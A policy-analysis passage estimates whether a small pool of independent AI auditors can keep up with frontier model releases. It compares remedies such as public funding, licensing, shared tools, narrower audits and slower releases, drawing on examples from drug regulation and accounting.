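Audits could quickly use up a small pool's capacity. As a rough calculation, suppose 300 people have the right skills, but three quarters work for the developers or left too recently to be independent. That leaves 75. If a thorough audit takes 15 people four months, it uses five person-years. Auditing six companies twice a year would then take 60 person-years, or 80% of the pool's annual capacity, and auditing them three times would take 90, or 120%. All these numbers are assumptions, but the pool could easily be big enough for annual audits and too small to examine every major release.

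Audits have to be repeated. For Catalini and colleagues, keeping AI systems in line with what people want is continuous maintenance. In their model, a fixed amount of human oversight is enough only while the gap between what agents can do and what people can check stays below a certain size. An auditor who finds a company's controls adequate in January may need more people in June to reach the same confidence.

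### Making a small pool go further

The table applies five possible remedies to the example in which 75 auditors face 90 person-years of work. The size of each change is assumed, so the table can help compare how the remedies work but not rank them.

| Remedy | Assumed effect | Load on auditors | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 120% | Late or careless audits |
| Public funding | 25 more auditors | 90% | Takes time to find or train them |
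| Licensing | 10% of auditors don't qualify | 133% | Makes the shortage worse at first |
| Shared tools | Each audit takes a third less work | 80% | Auditors share the tools' blind spots |
| Narrower audits | Each audit takes half the work | 60% | Nobody checks what is left out |
| Slower releases | Two major releases a year instead of three | 80% | Users wait longer for better models |

Catalini and colleagues argue that governments should treat the infrastructure for verification as a public good, because everyone benefits from it and no single company has enough reason to pay for it. Public money can also make auditors independent if a central fund pays them and a regulator assigns them. The money can come from industry fees instead of taxes. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that the US Food and Drug Administration uses to hire reviewers, and approval times for new drugs roughly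 halved over the following decade.

The sums available for open-source software are still small. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, describes $12.5 million in industry grants to help maintainers sort through security reports and fix the flaws. That would pay for 50 engineers for one year at $250,000 each, or about one for every 14 of the 680 projects to which Anthropic has reported flaws. But one full-time engineer could make a big difference to a project that depends on volunteers working in the evenings.

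Licensing would help buyers recognise a competent auditor, but the evidence from accounting isn't encouraging. US states gradually began to require 150 hours of university credit for a licence, about a year more than a normal degree. *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (Barrios, 2022) found that this rule reduced the number of people entering the profession, including good candidates, and found no sign that those who entered were better. A practical test, such as finding planted faults in an unfamiliar system, would probably keep out fewer good people than requiring extra years of study.

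Shared tools can help every auditor almost immediately, but they can also lead every auditor to make the same mistake. If six auditors use the same set of tests and it misses a dangerous ability, all six reports will miss it, and their agreement will look reassuring. Auditors could reduce this risk by sharing the routine parts, such as the software that runs tests and records the results, while designing some of the tests themselves.

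Narrower audits are the easiest way to fit the work to the people available, and the White House accord already moves partly toward them by calling for auditors to assess internal controls. An auditor can check whether a company ran its safety tests and showed the results to its board without being able to design such tests. That would free the few experts for the harder question of whether the tests are meaningful. But a narrow audit can mislead people who read only that the company passed, so the audit report has to state clearly what the auditors did not examine.

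Slower releases reduce the load immediately without making audits less thorough or requiring more auditors. Ordinary software teams can do this by limiting how many changes their agents may submit, as Meta does with daily caps on its automated tools. Even a small reduction helps: a team whose reviewers are at 95% of capacity cuts its average delay from 2 days to just over 1 by accepting 5% fewer changes. Slowing down is harder for AI developers, because a company that waits for its auditor may lose customers to one that doesn't. A regulator could reduce that risk by applying the same waiting period to every developer, and only to models much more capable than those auditors have already examined.
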